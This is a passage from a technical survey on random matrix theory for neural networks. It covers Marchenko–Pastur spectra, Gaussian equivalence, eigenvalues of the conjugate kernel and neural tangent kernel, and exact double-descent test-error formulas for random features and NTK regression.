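m(z) = ∫ dν(x) / ( x·(1 − γ − γz·m(z)) − z ).

The unknown m(z) appears on both sides of the equation, and in general one solves for it numerically. The Marchenko–Pastur map takes the true distribution ν to the distribution with transform m. For C = I the equation becomes quadratic, γz·m² − (1 − γ − z)·m + 1 = 0, and its solution contains the square root of (z − E₋)(z − E₊). For real z, this product is negative exactly when z is between the edges, so m has an imaginary part only there. Dividing that imaginary part by π gives the density above.

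All this applies to neural networks because the conjugate kernel is itself a sample covariance matrix, with neurons in the role of samples. Let φᵢ be the vector of neuron i's outputs on the n training inputs. Then

CK = (1/N) Σᵢ φᵢφᵢᵀ,

and for given inputs the vectors φᵢ are independent, because the neurons have independent random weights. The "true covariance" is the infinite-width kernel, the ratio γ is n/N, and the Marchenko–Pastur map converts the infinite-width spectrum into the spectrum at linear width. The entries of each φᵢ depend on one another, so this takes a stronger theorem than the one for independent coordinates. The version in Liao and Mahoney allows any activation of bounded slope and any fixed data matrix of bounded norm, which means that it can handle real images. They use it to calculate training and test errors for random ReLU features on handwritten ones and twos.

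### Test error as a trace

Ridge regression involves the same inverse matrix. Let λ again be the ridge penalty, and take the simplest case, linear regression with C = I and labels yⱼ = β·xⱼ + εⱼ, where the noise εⱼ has variance τ². With Q = (Ĉ + λI)⁻¹, the resolvent at z = −λ, the estimate β̂ misses the truth by

β̂ − β = −λQβ + Q · (1/n) Σⱼ εⱼxⱼ.

The test error is the squared length of this vector. Averaged over the noise, it is

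λ² βᵀQ²β + (τ²/n) tr(Q − λQ²).

All the randomness from the training inputs is now in Q. A deterministic equivalent of Q is a nonrandom matrix that can replace Q in normalized traces (1/n) tr(AQ) and products aᵀQb, for fixed, bounded A, a and b, without changing their limits. It need not be close to Q in any other sense. Here the equivalent is m(−λ)·I, whose eigenvalues are all equal, while those of Q remain spread out.

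Some care is needed with Q². Squaring the equivalent of Q would give m², which is too small, because the average of the squared eigenvalues is larger than the square of their average. But Q² is the derivative of the resolvent with respect to z, so its equivalent is m′(−λ)·I. The test error therefore converges to

λ²‖β‖² m′(−λ) + γτ² (m(−λ) − λm′(−λ)).

Liao and Mahoney treat the same example but print the m′ term with the opposite sign, which would make the error negative without noise. As λ goes to zero with d < n, the formula reduces to τ²·d/(n − d). The textbook formula for fixed d gives τ²·d/n, which is half the true error at n = 2d. As d approaches n, the true error diverges because the lower edge (1 − √γ)² approaches zero and Q contains the inverses of the eigenvalues.

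The resolvent also describes training that stops early. The gradient flow solution involves a matrix exponential, which we can write as a contour integral of the resolvent over z.

In the random features model, the derivation starts the same way. Mei and Montanari write the test error as the sum of a constant, a term with one inverse matrix, and a term with two. Averaging over the noise and the direction of the target leaves three traces. These are harder to evaluate because the inverted matrix is built from σ(WX), where X is the matrix of inputs, and the entries of σ(WX) depend on each other nonlinearly.

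### Replacing the nonlinearity by noise

Let g be a standard Gaussian variable, and split the activation function into a constant, a linear part and a remainder:

σ(z) = μ₀ + μ₁z + σ⊥(z), with μ₀ = E[σ(g)] and μ₁ = E[g·σ(g)].

The remainder σ⊥(g) has mean zero, is uncorrelated with g, and has variance μ\*² = E[σ(g)²] − μ₀² − μ₁². Gaussian equivalence allows the substitution

σ(wᵢ·xⱼ) → μ₀ + μ₁ wᵢ·xⱼ + μ\* ζᵢⱼ,

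where the ζᵢⱼ are standard Gaussians, independent of each other and of everything else. Under suitable conditions the substitution leaves the bulk spectrum, the training error and the test error unchanged in the linear-width limit.

At first sight this looks wrong, since σ⊥(wᵢ·xⱼ) is completely determined by wᵢ and xⱼ. It works because the remainders of different neurons are almost uncorrelated. Take two neurons whose weight vectors have length one and inner product ρ. For a Gaussian input x, an expansion of σ in Hermite polynomials, the polynomials that are uncorrelated under the Gaussian distribution, gives

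E[σ(wᵢ·x) σ(wₖ·x)] = μ₀² + μ₁²ρ + μ₂²ρ² + μ₃²ρ³ + …,

where μ₂, μ₃ and so on are the coefficients of the higher polynomials. Two random directions in d dimensions have an inner product of about 1/√d. The linear parts of the two neurons therefore have a covariance of order 1/√d, and the remainders have one of order 1/d.

Both covariances go to zero, but there are about N² pairs of neurons. The squared covariances of the linear parts add up to order N²/d, which at linear width is enough to shift all N eigenvalues by a constant amount. Those of the remainders add up to order N²/d², a constant, which can move only a few eigenvalues. One eigenvalue does move if μ₂ is not zero, because ρ² is never negative and so the small covariances all have the same sign. Liao and Mahoney keep a separate term for this eigenvalue in their version of the result. For the rest of the spectrum, the remainders can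 be treated as independent.

For ReLU the constants are

- μ₀ = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399,
- μ₁ = 1/2,
- μ\*² = 1/2 − 1/(2π) − 1/4 ≈ 0.091.

The output of a ReLU neuron has a variance of about 0.341, of which roughly 73% comes from the linear part and 27% counts as noise. For tanh, which is closer to a straight line, the noise share is about 7%.

### A worked example

The effect of finite width is easiest to see when the activation has no linear part. Let σ(z) = (cos z − 0.607)/0.447, for which μ₀ = μ₁ = 0 and μ\* = 1, and take n = 2000 training samples and N = 1500 neurons.

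With random inputs and infinite width, Gaussian equivalence reduces the conjugate kernel to the identity matrix, except for one eigenvalue that μ₂ shifts.

With 1500 neurons, the kernel is an average of 1500 rank-one matrices, so at least 500 of its 2000 eigenvalues are zero. The others follow the Marchenko–Pastur law with γ = 2000/1500 = 4/3, which has edges at (1 − 1.155)² ≈ 0.024 and (1 + 1.155)² ≈ 4.64. Fan and Wang proved that for activations without a linear part, the limiting spectrum is this law regardless of the input data's spectrum, as long as the inputs are nearly perpendicular. They also extend the calculation to several hidden layers by applying the Marchenko–Pastur map once per layer.

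The difference affects training because the eigenvalues set the rates at which the components of the error shrink. If gradient flow trains only the output weights, nearly all these rates are equal at infinite width. With 1500 neurons, a quarter of the components never shrink, and the slowest of the others takes about 42 times as long to shrink as at infinite width.

The same law also gives the width needed to approach the infinite-width kernel. Keeping the smallest eigenvalue above 3/4 of its limiting value requires (1 − √γ)² ≥ 0.75, or about 56 neurons per sample (111,000 in total), provided no eigenvalue falls below the edge of the bulk. The first step of the proof by Du and colleagues needs a width of order n² log n for the same guarantee, although that step concerns the kernel of the first layer and has to cover arbitrary inputs.

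### When the replacement is proved

Researchers used Gaussian equivalence before they had a general proof. Mei and Montanari derived a formula for the limiting test error of random features ridge regression, and observed that a model with the Gaussian substitute features has exactly the same formula. They omit the proof for the Gaussian model, which they describe as a simpler version of the proof for random features.

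This argument is limited to ridge regression, where the solution has an explicit formula. Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, proved the equivalence for other losses, including the logistic loss, using a method based on Lindeberg's proof of the central limit theorem. They replace the nonlinear features with Gaussian ones, one training sample at a time, and show that each replacement changes the minimum of the training objective so little that the total effect of all n replacements vanishes. The changes are small because the prediction is a sum over N neurons, which is nearly Gaussian provided no single output weight dominates. For the test error, they add two small terms to the training objective and differentiate the minimum with respect to their coefficients.

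The proof in *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks* (Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues, 2020) concerns a different quantity, the joint distribution of a few weighted sums of the features. It does not need random first-layer weights, so it can cover weights from an earlier training run, as long as not too many pairs of neurons are strongly correlated.

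| Source | What matches | Inputs and first-layer weights | Activation | Training and target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and Montanari | Test error | Both uniform on spheres | Grows at most exponentially; μ₀, μ₁ and μ\* nonzero | Ridge regression with λ > 0; linear target plus a random nonlinear part |
| Hu and Lu | Training and test error | Both Gaussian | Odd, with three bounded derivatives | Smooth convex loss, strongly convex penalty; target depends on one projection of the input |
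| Goldt and colleagues | Distribution of a few weighted sums of features | Gaussian inputs; given weights with few strong correlations | Three derivatives, or bounded slope with a slower rate | Bounded output weights that avoid certain directions |

The theorem of Hu and Lu requires an odd activation function, so it does not cover ReLU, the most common choice. They regard this as a limitation of the proof, and their ReLU simulations already agree closely with the Gaussian model at d = 200 and n = 600. Goldt and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the coefficient μ₂, which is zero for odd functions. When μ₂ is not zero, the remainders share a common component, and the weighted sums are Gaussian only if the output weights nearly cancel along it. They also conjecture that the equivalence extends to inputs produced by deep generative networks and to weights fitted to the data. Their experiments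 with image generators pre-trained on CIFAR support this conjecture, but they do not prove it.

All of these results depend on how n and N compare with d. Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, let both grow like d² and found that the equivalence can fail. Their main example is a single-index target, which depends on the input x only through its projection u·x on one direction u. With n of order d², the model can learn the quadratic part of such a target, so its output contains a multiple of (u·x)² − 1. This term has a skewed distribution, which a Gaussian with the same mean and variance does not reproduce. The predicted errors are still correct if training and testing both use squared loss, because squared loss depends only on means and covariances. They are wrong if either uses another loss, such as the hinge loss or the share of wrong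 classifications. Wen and colleagues fix this by keeping the term that depends on u·x and replacing only the rest with Gaussian variables.

In their simulations, d is 50 and n/d² is 0.5, so n is 1250. A single dataset does not determine how n scales with d, so one could also describe these numbers as linear width with n/d = 25. For CIFAR-10, n/d is about 16 but n/d² is only 0.005, so the linear regime is the better description if the pixel count is the relevant dimension.

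None of these theorems covers a first layer trained on the same data, and even one large gradient step can break the equivalence.

### Other methods, and which of them are proofs

The traces in the test error of a random features model contain W and X both inside and outside the inverse. A linear pencil handles this with a larger block matrix, made of simpler pieces, whose inverse contains the desired expression as one of its blocks. For example, the inverse of the block matrix with rows (A, B) and (0, C) has −A⁻¹BC⁻¹ in its upper right corner, so a product containing two inverses becomes a block of a single inverse.

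Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel in High Dimensions*, use linear pencils and operator-valued free probability to find the test error of regression with the NTK. Free probability is a calculus for large random matrices whose eigenvectors are unrelated, so that the spectra of two matrices determine the spectrum of their sum or product. The operator-valued version does the same for block matrices. Both techniques are rigorous, but they apply only after one replaces the nonlinear features with linear features plus noise, and Adlam and Pennington rely on earlier proofs to justify that replacement.

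Mei and Montanari give a complete proof using a related block matrix of size N + n with five adjustable parameters. The derivative of log det(M + sB) with respect to s, at s = 0, is tr(M⁻¹B), so differentiating the log-determinant of their matrix produces all three traces. To find the log-determinant, they remove one neuron at a time, much as in the derivation that leaves out one sample. The removed neuron is not independent of the others, because they all act on the same inputs. To handle this dependence, they split every vector into a component along the removed neuron's weights, which accounts for most of the dependence, and a perpendicular remainder.

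Physicists call the leave-one-out idea the cavity method. They remove one variable, calculate how the rest of the system responds, and require the answer to be consistent with every other variable behaving the same way. This is a heuristic unless the neglected terms are bounded.

The replica method is also a heuristic, and it is harder to justify. It is used to compute the average of log Z, where Z is a sum over all possible weights in which those with a low training loss count most. This average is usually too hard to compute directly, but the average of Zᵏ for a whole number k is easier because it describes k copies of the network with the same training data. The method extends the formula for whole numbers to all k, then lets k go to zero, where (Zᵏ − 1)/k becomes log Z. No general theorem justifies the extension.

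The replica method's predictions nevertheless have a good record in this setting. Hu and Lu call the method non-rigorous, but note that its formulas for the Gaussian model with convex losses and a ridge penalty were later proved. Goldt and colleagues attribute that proof to Dhifallah and Lu. The more general formula that Goldt and colleagues give for data from deep generators agrees with simulations but is still unproved.

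## Eigenvalues of the network's kernels at initialization

For random initial weights, random matrix theory gives the limiting eigenvalue distributions of both the conjugate kernel and the NTK. When the number of training samples n grows in proportion to the input dimension d, the conjugate kernel affects the whole NTK spectrum. When n instead grows in proportion to Nd, the number of first-layer weights, the conjugate kernel affects only a vanishing fraction of the NTK's eigenvalues.

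### The conjugate kernel, layer by layer

Fan and Wang credit the first exact result for one hidden layer to Pennington and Worah (2017), who assumed inputs with independent Gaussian coordinates. Louart, Liao and Couillet (2018) applied the Marchenko–Pastur map to general inputs, so only the infinite-width kernel remains to be determined.

Suppose that the inputs have length one and that the activation is centred and scaled, so that E[σ(g)] = 0 and E[σ(g)²] = 1 for a standard Gaussian g. Let b = E[σ′(g)], which equals the coefficient μ₁ in Gaussian equivalence. For two inputs with inner product ρ, the kernel entry is b²ρ plus terms in ρ² and higher powers, which do not affect the bulk if the inputs are nearly perpendicular. The diagonal entries all equal 1. The infinite-width kernel is therefore close to

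b² XᵀX + (1 − b²) I,

which means that every eigenvalue κ of XᵀX becomes b²κ + 1 − b².

Fan and Wang (2020) proved that this calculation can be repeated for any fixed number of layers, because nearly perpendicular inputs produce nearly perpendicular outputs. Let ν₀ be the limiting spectrum of XᵀX, νₗ that of the conjugate kernel after layer l, and MP the Marchenko–Pastur map with ratio n/N. Then

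νₗ = MP( (1 − b²) + b² νₗ₋₁ ),

where the expression in brackets means that every eigenvalue is multiplied by b² and then increased by 1 − b².

The variance of the eigenvalues shows what the two operations do. Their mean stays at 1. The rescaling multiplies the variance by b⁴, and the Marchenko–Pastur map adds n/N, so

Vₗ = b⁴ Vₗ₋₁ + n/N.

At infinite width the second term vanishes. If the activation is nonlinear, b² is below 1, so the bulk contracts towards a single point as layers are added. At linear width, the variance instead converges to (n/N)/(1 − b⁴).

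In one of Fan and Wang's simulations, n is 3000, d is 1000, and the network has five hidden layers of 6000 neurons with a rescaled arctangent activation. The value of b² is about 0.956, and the eigenvalue variance starts at n/d = 3. Under the recursion, it rises to about 4.0 after five layers, whereas at infinite width it would fall to about 1.9. The simulated spectra closely match the theoretical limits.

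The theorem requires all inner products between different inputs, and all deviations of their squared lengths from 1, to be much smaller than n^(−1/4). Independent random inputs satisfy this easily when d is proportional to n, since their inner products are at most about √(log n / d). The coordinates of an input may depend on each other. For example, the theorem covers Gaussian inputs whose variance differs across directions, as long as no direction dominates. The theorem also requires an activation with two bounded derivatives, which excludes ReLU.

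### Why training the first layer lifts the spectrum

The first-layer part of the two-layer NTK, which comes from training W, is the entrywise product of XᵀX and a matrix whose (j, k) entry is the average over neurons of aᵢ² σ′(wᵢ·xⱼ) σ′(wᵢ·xₖ). Let the output weights have variance one, and let c = E[σ′(g)²]. The diagonal entries of the product are close to c. Off the diagonal, the average over neurons is close to b², with a random error of order 1/√N. Multiplying by xⱼ·xₖ, which is of order 1/√d, gives off-diagonal entries of b² xⱼ·xₖ with an error of order 1/√(Nd).

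There are n² such errors, and their squares add up to order n²/(Nd). Spread over n eigenvalues, this gives an average squared shift of order n/(Nd), which vanishes in the linear-width regime. For the bulk, the first-layer part is therefore equivalent to

b² XᵀX + (c − b²) I.

If b = 0, as for any even activation, the term added to the conjugate kernel is a multiple of the identity, so the NTK's bulk is the conjugate kernel's bulk shifted by c. *Eigenvalue Distribution of the Neural Tangent Kernel in the Quadratic Scaling* (Benigni and Paquette, 2025) describes the NTK's bulk this way for activations in general, but Fan and Wang's formula keeps the term b² XᵀX when b is not zero. Whether or not b is zero, the added constant c − b², the variance of σ′(g), shifts the bulk away from zero.

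In the earlier example with a cosine activation, where a quarter of the conjugate kernel's eigenvalues are zero, b = 0 and c ≈ 2.16. Training both layers raises the zero eigenvalues to about 2.16 and moves the rest of the bulk from the range 0.024 to 4.64 to a range of about 2.19 to 6.80. At infinite width, nearly all the eigenvalues would be 3.16. The slowest components in the bulk now shrink at a rate only about a third lower than at infinite width.

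For L hidden layers, Fan and Wang showed that the NTK has the same limiting spectrum as

r I + CK_L + Σₗ b^(2(L−l)) CKₗ, with l running from 0 to L − 1.

Here CKₗ is the conjugate kernel after layer l, CK₀ is XᵀX, and r is the sum of cᵏ − b²ᵏ for k from 1 to L. In the five-layer arctangent network, r is about 2.6.

Fan and Wang also tested both formulas on 5000 images from CIFAR-10, using a network with five hidden layers of 10,000 neurons each. Natural images are far from perpendicular to each other because they share a few strong patterns, so Fan and Wang first removed the ten directions in which the images vary most. Both predicted spectra then agreed closely with the observed ones. Without this step, the prediction still matched for the conjugate kernel but not for the NTK.

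The entrywise product probably explains the difference. Ten strong directions contribute a matrix of rank at most ten to XᵀX, which cannot affect the bulk of 5000 eigenvalues. But the entrywise product of such a matrix with a full-rank matrix can have full rank. The agreement on CIFAR-10 therefore supports the NTK formula only for images with their strongest shared directions removed.

### When the sample size is proportional to Nd

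The first-layer part stops being simple when n/(Nd) no longer vanishes. Benigni and Paquette studied this case with N/d also fixed, so n grows like d² and the number of weights is comparable to the number of samples.

For each sample, the gradient of the output with respect to the first layer is a vector of Nd numbers, and the first-layer part of the NTK holds the inner products between these vectors. Once the weights are fixed, the vectors for different samples are independent, so this part has the structure of a sample covariance matrix, with n vectors in Nd dimensions. Benigni and Paquette proved that the NTK's limiting spectrum is obtained by applying the Marchenko–Pastur map with ratio n/(Nd) to a distribution π that depends on σ′ and the output weights. Their theorem assumes inputs with independent coordinates, Gaussian first-layer weights, and bounded, independent output weights with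 mean zero. It excludes activations whose derivative jumps, such as ReLU.

The distribution π describes the covariance of a single gradient vector. It is harder to find than in the conjugate kernel because the input appears twice, once directly and once inside σ′. Benigni and Paquette split the derivative into three pieces,

σ′(z) = b + αz + ψ(z), with α = E[g·σ′(g)],

and replace ψ by independent noise of variance β² = E[ψ(g)²]. The constant b produces a matrix of rank at most d, which is too small to affect n eigenvalues when n is of order d².

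If all the output weights are +1 or −1, there is an explicit formula for π. Take N ≤ d, and let κ₁, …, κ_N be the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between the neurons' weight vectors, scaled to have length about one. The values in π are then α²χ + β², where χ is

- κᵢ + κⱼ, for a fraction N/(2d) of the values,
- 0, for another N/(2d),
- a single κᵢ, for the remaining 1 − N/d.

The sums κᵢ + κⱼ arise because the input appears twice, and they have no counterpart in the conjugate kernel.

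For an odd activation such as tanh, σ′ is even and α is zero. All the values in π then equal the variance of σ′(g), and the NTK's bulk follows the ordinary Marchenko–Pastur law, with edges at

Var(σ′(g)) · (1 ± √(n/(Nd)))².

The lower edge reaches zero at n = Nd, when there are as many first-layer weights as samples. With N = d = 1000 and n = 500,000, the edges are at 0.086 and 2.9 times the variance. With 2000 samples, the same formula gives 0.91 and 1.09 times the variance, close to the single point found by the linear-width calculation for this part of the spectrum.

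The conjugate kernel no longer affects the bulk because its rank is at most N. Adding a matrix of rank N changes the share of eigenvalues below any given level by at most N/n, which is of order 1/d here and equals 0.2% in the example with 500,000 samples. The conjugate kernel's nonzero eigenvalues can still be very large. With the activation scaled to E[σ(g)²] = 1, its trace is about n, so these eigenvalues average at least n/N = 500 in the same example. The theorem does not describe these outliers, which correspond to the directions that gradient flow learns fastest.

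### The smallest eigenvalue and the width needed to fit any labels

Even if the bulk of the eigenvalues converges to a limiting distribution, a few eigenvalues could still be zero, and a single zero eigenvalue would prevent the linearized network from fitting arbitrary labels. Montanari and Zhong (2020) ruled out zero eigenvalues for inputs drawn uniformly from a sphere. They studied the part of the kernel that comes from the first-layer weights, with output weights of ±1, and let n grow like any power of d except close to the integer powers d², d³ and so on. They showed that the smallest eigenvalue converges to a positive constant if n is greater than d and Nd is larger than n by a factor that is a power of log(Nd).

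When n is much smaller than d², this constant is the variance of σ′(g), and Fan and Wang's formula shifts the spectrum up by the same amount. The theorem covers ReLU, for which the constant is 1/4. When n is between d² and d³, the constant excludes the contribution of the linear part of σ′, and for ReLU it drops to about 0.09.

Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, give a short version of the proof for activations with a bounded derivative and n ≥ d. Let K be the infinite-width kernel and K_N the kernel at width N.

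1. K_N is an average of N independent random matrices, one for each neuron. Each has rank up to d, because a neuron has d trainable weights.
2. The proof bounds K^(−1/2) K_N K^(−1/2) − I instead of K_N − K. The eigenvalues of K range from order one to order n, so an error that is small compared with the largest could still swamp the smallest.
3. After this rescaling, each neuron's matrix has norm at most of order n/d, since the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX is of order n/d for random inputs of length one.
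4. A standard inequality for sums of independent random matrices, the matrix Bernstein inequality, then shows that the average deviates from its expectation by at most about √(n log n / (Nd)).

When Nd is much larger than n log n, the deviation is small, and every eigenvalue of K_N, including the smallest, is within a small percentage of the corresponding eigenvalue of K.

A width of n/d, up to logarithmic factors, is therefore enough for the linearized model to fit any labels. Montanari and Zhong also show that a nonlinear network with 2N neurons can approximate the linearized model arbitrarily well by pairing neurons with slightly different weights.

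There is a matching upper bound on n if the weights are not extremely large. Montanari and Zhong proved that such a network can fit noticeably more than half of n random ±1 labels, with a margin that is not extremely small, only if n is at most of order Nd log d. Some restriction of this kind is necessary because a few neurons with a suitable sawtooth-shaped activation can memorize any number of points, though the fit is fragile.

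They tested this threshold for ReLU in simulations with d = 20, where the labels were a fourth-degree polynomial of one projection of the input, plus noise. For many combinations of n and Nd, they drew ten random datasets and networks, counted how often the kernel was singular, and computed the training error of the smallest weight changes that best fit the data. The training error dropped to zero where the kernel stopped being singular, close to Nd = n. For 4304 samples, one of the sizes they examined more closely, the threshold is about 215 neurons, while the polynomial bounds n² and n⁶ would be 18.5 million and 6 × 10²¹.

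### From the linearized model to gradient descent

The comparison favors the linearized model, because most of the polynomial widths come from stronger results, which guarantee that gradient descent on the actual network succeeds. Montanari and Zhong also use their eigenvalue bound to prove a result of this kind. Their proof assumes a smooth activation, paired neurons with opposite output signs, and an output α times as large as under the NTK scaling. Gradient flow then reaches zero training error if Nd exceeds n by logarithmic factors and α is at least a constant times n/√(Nd).

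At linear width, n/√(Nd) is itself a constant. A large enough fixed α therefore guarantees that the network fits its training data, whereas a width of order n/d would require α to grow like √n. The theorem also bounds the difference between the trained network's predictions and those of the linearized model by a constant times

(1/α) · √(n²/(Nd)) + (1/α²) · √(n⁵/(Nd⁴)).

With α fixed, this goes to zero only if Nd is much larger than both n² and n⁵/d⁴. At linear width both terms stay constant, so the theorem guarantees a perfect fit but not that training is lazy. Montanari and Zhong suspect that the stronger width condition is an artefact of the proof.

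### What random inputs contribute

The polynomial bounds also have to cover badly arranged inputs. Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar (2024), in *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data*, separated the effect of the data from that of the width. They consider ReLU networks and any inputs of length one. One of their lemmas shows that the smallest eigenvalue of the first-layer part is at least of order λ₁ if the width is of order

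(‖X‖²/λ₁) log n.

Here ‖X‖ is again the largest singular value of the data matrix, and λ₁ is the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width matrix with entries E[σ′(w·xⱼ) σ′(w·xₖ)].

Random inputs reduce ‖X‖² from as much as n to about n/d, as in the bound by Oymak and Soltanolkotabi. In high dimensions they are also far apart, which keeps λ₁ from shrinking quickly. Together, these effects give the width of about (n/d) log n. For arbitrary inputs, the lemma requires at most (n/λ₁) log n neurons, still far fewer than the n²/λ² in the first step of the proof by Du and colleagues, which controls every kernel entry separately.

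Increasing the width does not stop close inputs from making the smallest eigenvalue small. If two inputs are a small distance δ apart, the network's gradients at them are nearly equal, and Karhadkar and colleagues prove that the smallest eigenvalue is at most of order δ. They also prove a lower bound of order δ²/d³, up to logarithmic factors, when every input is at least δ away from all the others and from their negatives.

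If the dimension d stays fixed while n grows, even random inputs get close together. For uniform inputs on a sphere, the smallest eigenvalue lies between about n^(−4/(d−1)) and n^(−2/(d−1)). In three dimensions these are 1/n² and 1/n, so the bound n⁶/λ⁴ of Du and colleagues becomes at least n¹⁰. The smallest eigenvalue stays of order one only if the dimension grows at least as fast as log n, which it easily does in the linear-width regime.

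Later results for deep networks also rely on well-spread random data. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) lists a bound by Nguyen and colleagues for deep ReLU networks that requires one layer to have about n log n neurons. The result of Bombari and colleagues for widths of about √n limits how much wider each layer can be than the one before it, starting from the input, so the input dimension must also be at least of order √n. CIFAR-10's input dimension is large enough, but its images are not evenly spread.

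## Exact test-error curves for networks with fixed features

A kernel's eigenvalues determine how fast a network fits its training data, but the error on new data also depends on how the target aligns with the eigenvectors. Mei and Montanari derived this test error for random features regression, and Adlam and Pennington did so for NTK regression. Both results hold in the limit where n, d and N grow in proportion. In this limit the error depends on only a few ratios, so one can plot it against the width and compare upper bounds from other theories with the true value.

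### The random features formula

In Mei and Montanari's set-up, the inputs are uniform on a sphere of radius √d and the first-layer weight vectors are uniform on the unit sphere. The labels are yⱼ = β·xⱼ + εⱼ, where the noise εⱼ has variance τ². The output weights minimize

(1/n) Σⱼ (yⱼ − Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·xⱼ))² + λ(N/d)‖a‖².

The theorem also covers some nonlinear targets, which the next section takes up.

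The limiting test error depends on N/d, n/d, the target's variance ‖β‖², the noise variance τ², the penalty λ, and the constants μ₁ and μ\* from Gaussian equivalence. Let S = μ₁²/μ\*² be the ratio of the linear to the nonlinear variance in a neuron's output, which is about 2.75 for ReLU, and let t² = (N/d)(n/d)λ/μ\*². The formula starts from two equations for two positive unknowns:

u = (N/d) / ( t + v + Sv/(1 + Suv) )

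v = (n/d) / ( t + u + Su/(1 + Suv) )

Mei and Montanari write these equations with complex numbers whose imaginary parts are u and v. Up to scaling, u and v are the traces of the two diagonal blocks of an inverse matrix, one block for the neurons and one for the samples.

The system reduces to a single equation. Let q = Suv and g = q/S + q/(1 + q). Multiplying each equation by its denominator gives tu = N/d − g and tv = n/d − g, and multiplying these two results together gives

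(1 − gd/N)(1 − gd/n) = λq/μ₁².

As q grows, the left side falls and the right side rises, so the equation has exactly one solution with gd below both N and n. The product gd is the effective number of fitted parameters. Without a penalty, it equals the smaller of N and n, and it shrinks as λ grows.

The test error is ‖β‖²·B + τ²·V, where B and V are ratios of polynomials. Mei and Montanari print them as long expressions in uv, which simplify to

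B = (n/d)(N/d + q²/S) / D

V = ( g²(1 + q)² + (N/d − 2g)q² ) / D

D = (Nn/d² − g²)(1 + q)² − ((N + n)/d − 2g)q².

### Why the error peaks when the width equals the sample size

The formula is easiest to interpret as λ goes to zero. In that limit q solves q/S + q/(1 + q) = min(N, n)/d. For N below n, the test error becomes

( ‖β‖²/(1 + q) + τ² ) · n/(n − N) − τ²,

and for N above n it becomes

E∞ + ( ‖β‖²/(1 + q) + τ² ) · n/(N − n),

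where E∞, the error for N much larger than n, does not depend on N. Both expressions go to infinity at the interpolation threshold N = n, so the error falls a second time once the width passes the threshold. This pattern is known as double descent.

The peak occurs even without label noise. When N is below n, the best output weights would still have an error of ‖β‖²/(1 + q) with unlimited data. This unexplained part of the target acts like label noise in the regression, and the factor n/(n − N) amplifies both. Mei and Montanari describe both the bias and the variance as diverging, but they average only over the label noise, so their "bias" still contains the effects of random inputs and weights. In ordinary linear regression on the inputs, only the variance diverges.

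Above the threshold, q depends on n/d but no longer on N, so the excess over E∞ shrinks in proportion to n/(N − n). The table shows the formula's values for ReLU with three samples per input dimension. The B columns give the test error for a noiseless target of variance one, and V is the additional error per unit of noise variance.

| N/n | B, no penalty | V, no penalty | B, λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
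| 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 1 | Infinite | Infinite | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 1.32 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.044 | 0.43 | 0.045 |
| Much larger | 0.028 | 0.32 | 0.029 |

Without a penalty or noise, the lowest test error below the threshold is about 0.62, near N = n/2. Above the threshold, the error drops below 0.62 once N reaches about 1.25n, and a very wide network has less than a twentieth of that error.

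Mei and Montanari simulated the noiseless case at n/d = 3 for several values of d, with penalties of 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻³, and averaged 20 runs at each width. The simulated errors closely followed the predicted curve. Further simulations, which included noisy labels and nonlinear targets, also matched the predictions closely with only 100 input dimensions and 300 samples.

The theorem requires a fixed positive λ. Mei and Montanari let λ go to zero only after taking n, d and N to infinity, and they conjecture that regression with no penalty has the same limiting error.

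### The penalty that is already in the features

A small penalty removes the divergence. With λ = 0.001, the infinite peak in the example becomes a low hump, where the error reaches about 0.63 at a width slightly below N = n. Mei and Montanari also plotted the error with the best λ for each width, and it decreased steadily as N grew. For every fixed λ they plotted, the error was lowest at widths far above n.

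One explanation is the size of the output weights. The penalty term (N/d)‖a‖² rises up to the threshold because the few solutions that nearly fit the data need large weights. It falls beyond the threshold because a wider network has more solutions, including some with smaller weights. By this measure, adding neurons beyond the threshold makes the fitted model simpler.

At large widths the best penalty can be zero. When N is much larger than n, the conjugate kernel is close to μ₁²XᵀX/d + μ\*²I, apart from one large eigenvalue for activations with a nonzero mean. The nonlinear part of the activation therefore adds a constant to the diagonal, as a ridge penalty would, which Mei and Montanari call self-induced regularization. An explicit penalty adds λn/d to the same diagonal. For a linear target, the best ratio between the diagonal constant and the coefficient of XᵀX/d is τ²/‖β‖². With no penalty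 the ratio is already μ\*²/μ₁² = 1/S, so a positive λ helps only if τ²/‖β‖² is larger.

The critical signal-to-noise ratio ‖β‖²/τ² is therefore S, or 2.75 for ReLU. Mei and Montanari give it as a function of both S and n/d, but n/d cancels. Their formal proposition swaps the cases above and below this ratio, but their text and plots correctly show that a penalty raises test error at a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 and lowers it at 1/10.

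### Training the first layer too: where a second peak comes from

In NTK regression, the network has N(d + 1) trainable weights instead of N. Adlam and Pennington noticed that the ranks of the two parts of the NTK suggest two peaks. The rank of each part is at most the number of weights it comes from, which is Nd for the first-layer part and N for the conjugate kernel. Either matrix needs rank n to be invertible. As the width increases for a fixed dataset:

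- Around Nd = n, the first-layer part becomes invertible. The number of parameters is then close to n. Some eigenvalues are barely above zero, and inverting them amplifies any part of the labels that the model cannot explain.
- Around N = n, the conjugate kernel becomes invertible. The number of parameters is then about nd, which is of order n² if d is proportional to n.

Ranks show only where the test error might rise, so Adlam and Pennington calculated the error itself in the linear-width limit, which covers widths around N = n. They used Gaussian inputs and noisy labels from a wide random network. For some noise levels and activations, they found a finite bump in the error near N = n. The error does not diverge because the first-layer part keeps the bulk of the spectrum away from zero. Reducing the variance of the initial output weights shrinks the first-layer part, and the bump grows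 into the sharp peak of the random features model. Together with the peak near Nd = n, this gives the error curve three descents.

Their formula also connects the test error to quantities that anyone can compute from the training set. Suppose the network's initial output is zero, and let K be the NTK on the training samples. The test error, measured against noisy labels, is then

(training error) / ( (λ/n) tr (K + λI)⁻¹ )².

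Statisticians have long used this expression, called generalized cross-validation, as an estimate of test error. Here it is exact in the limit.

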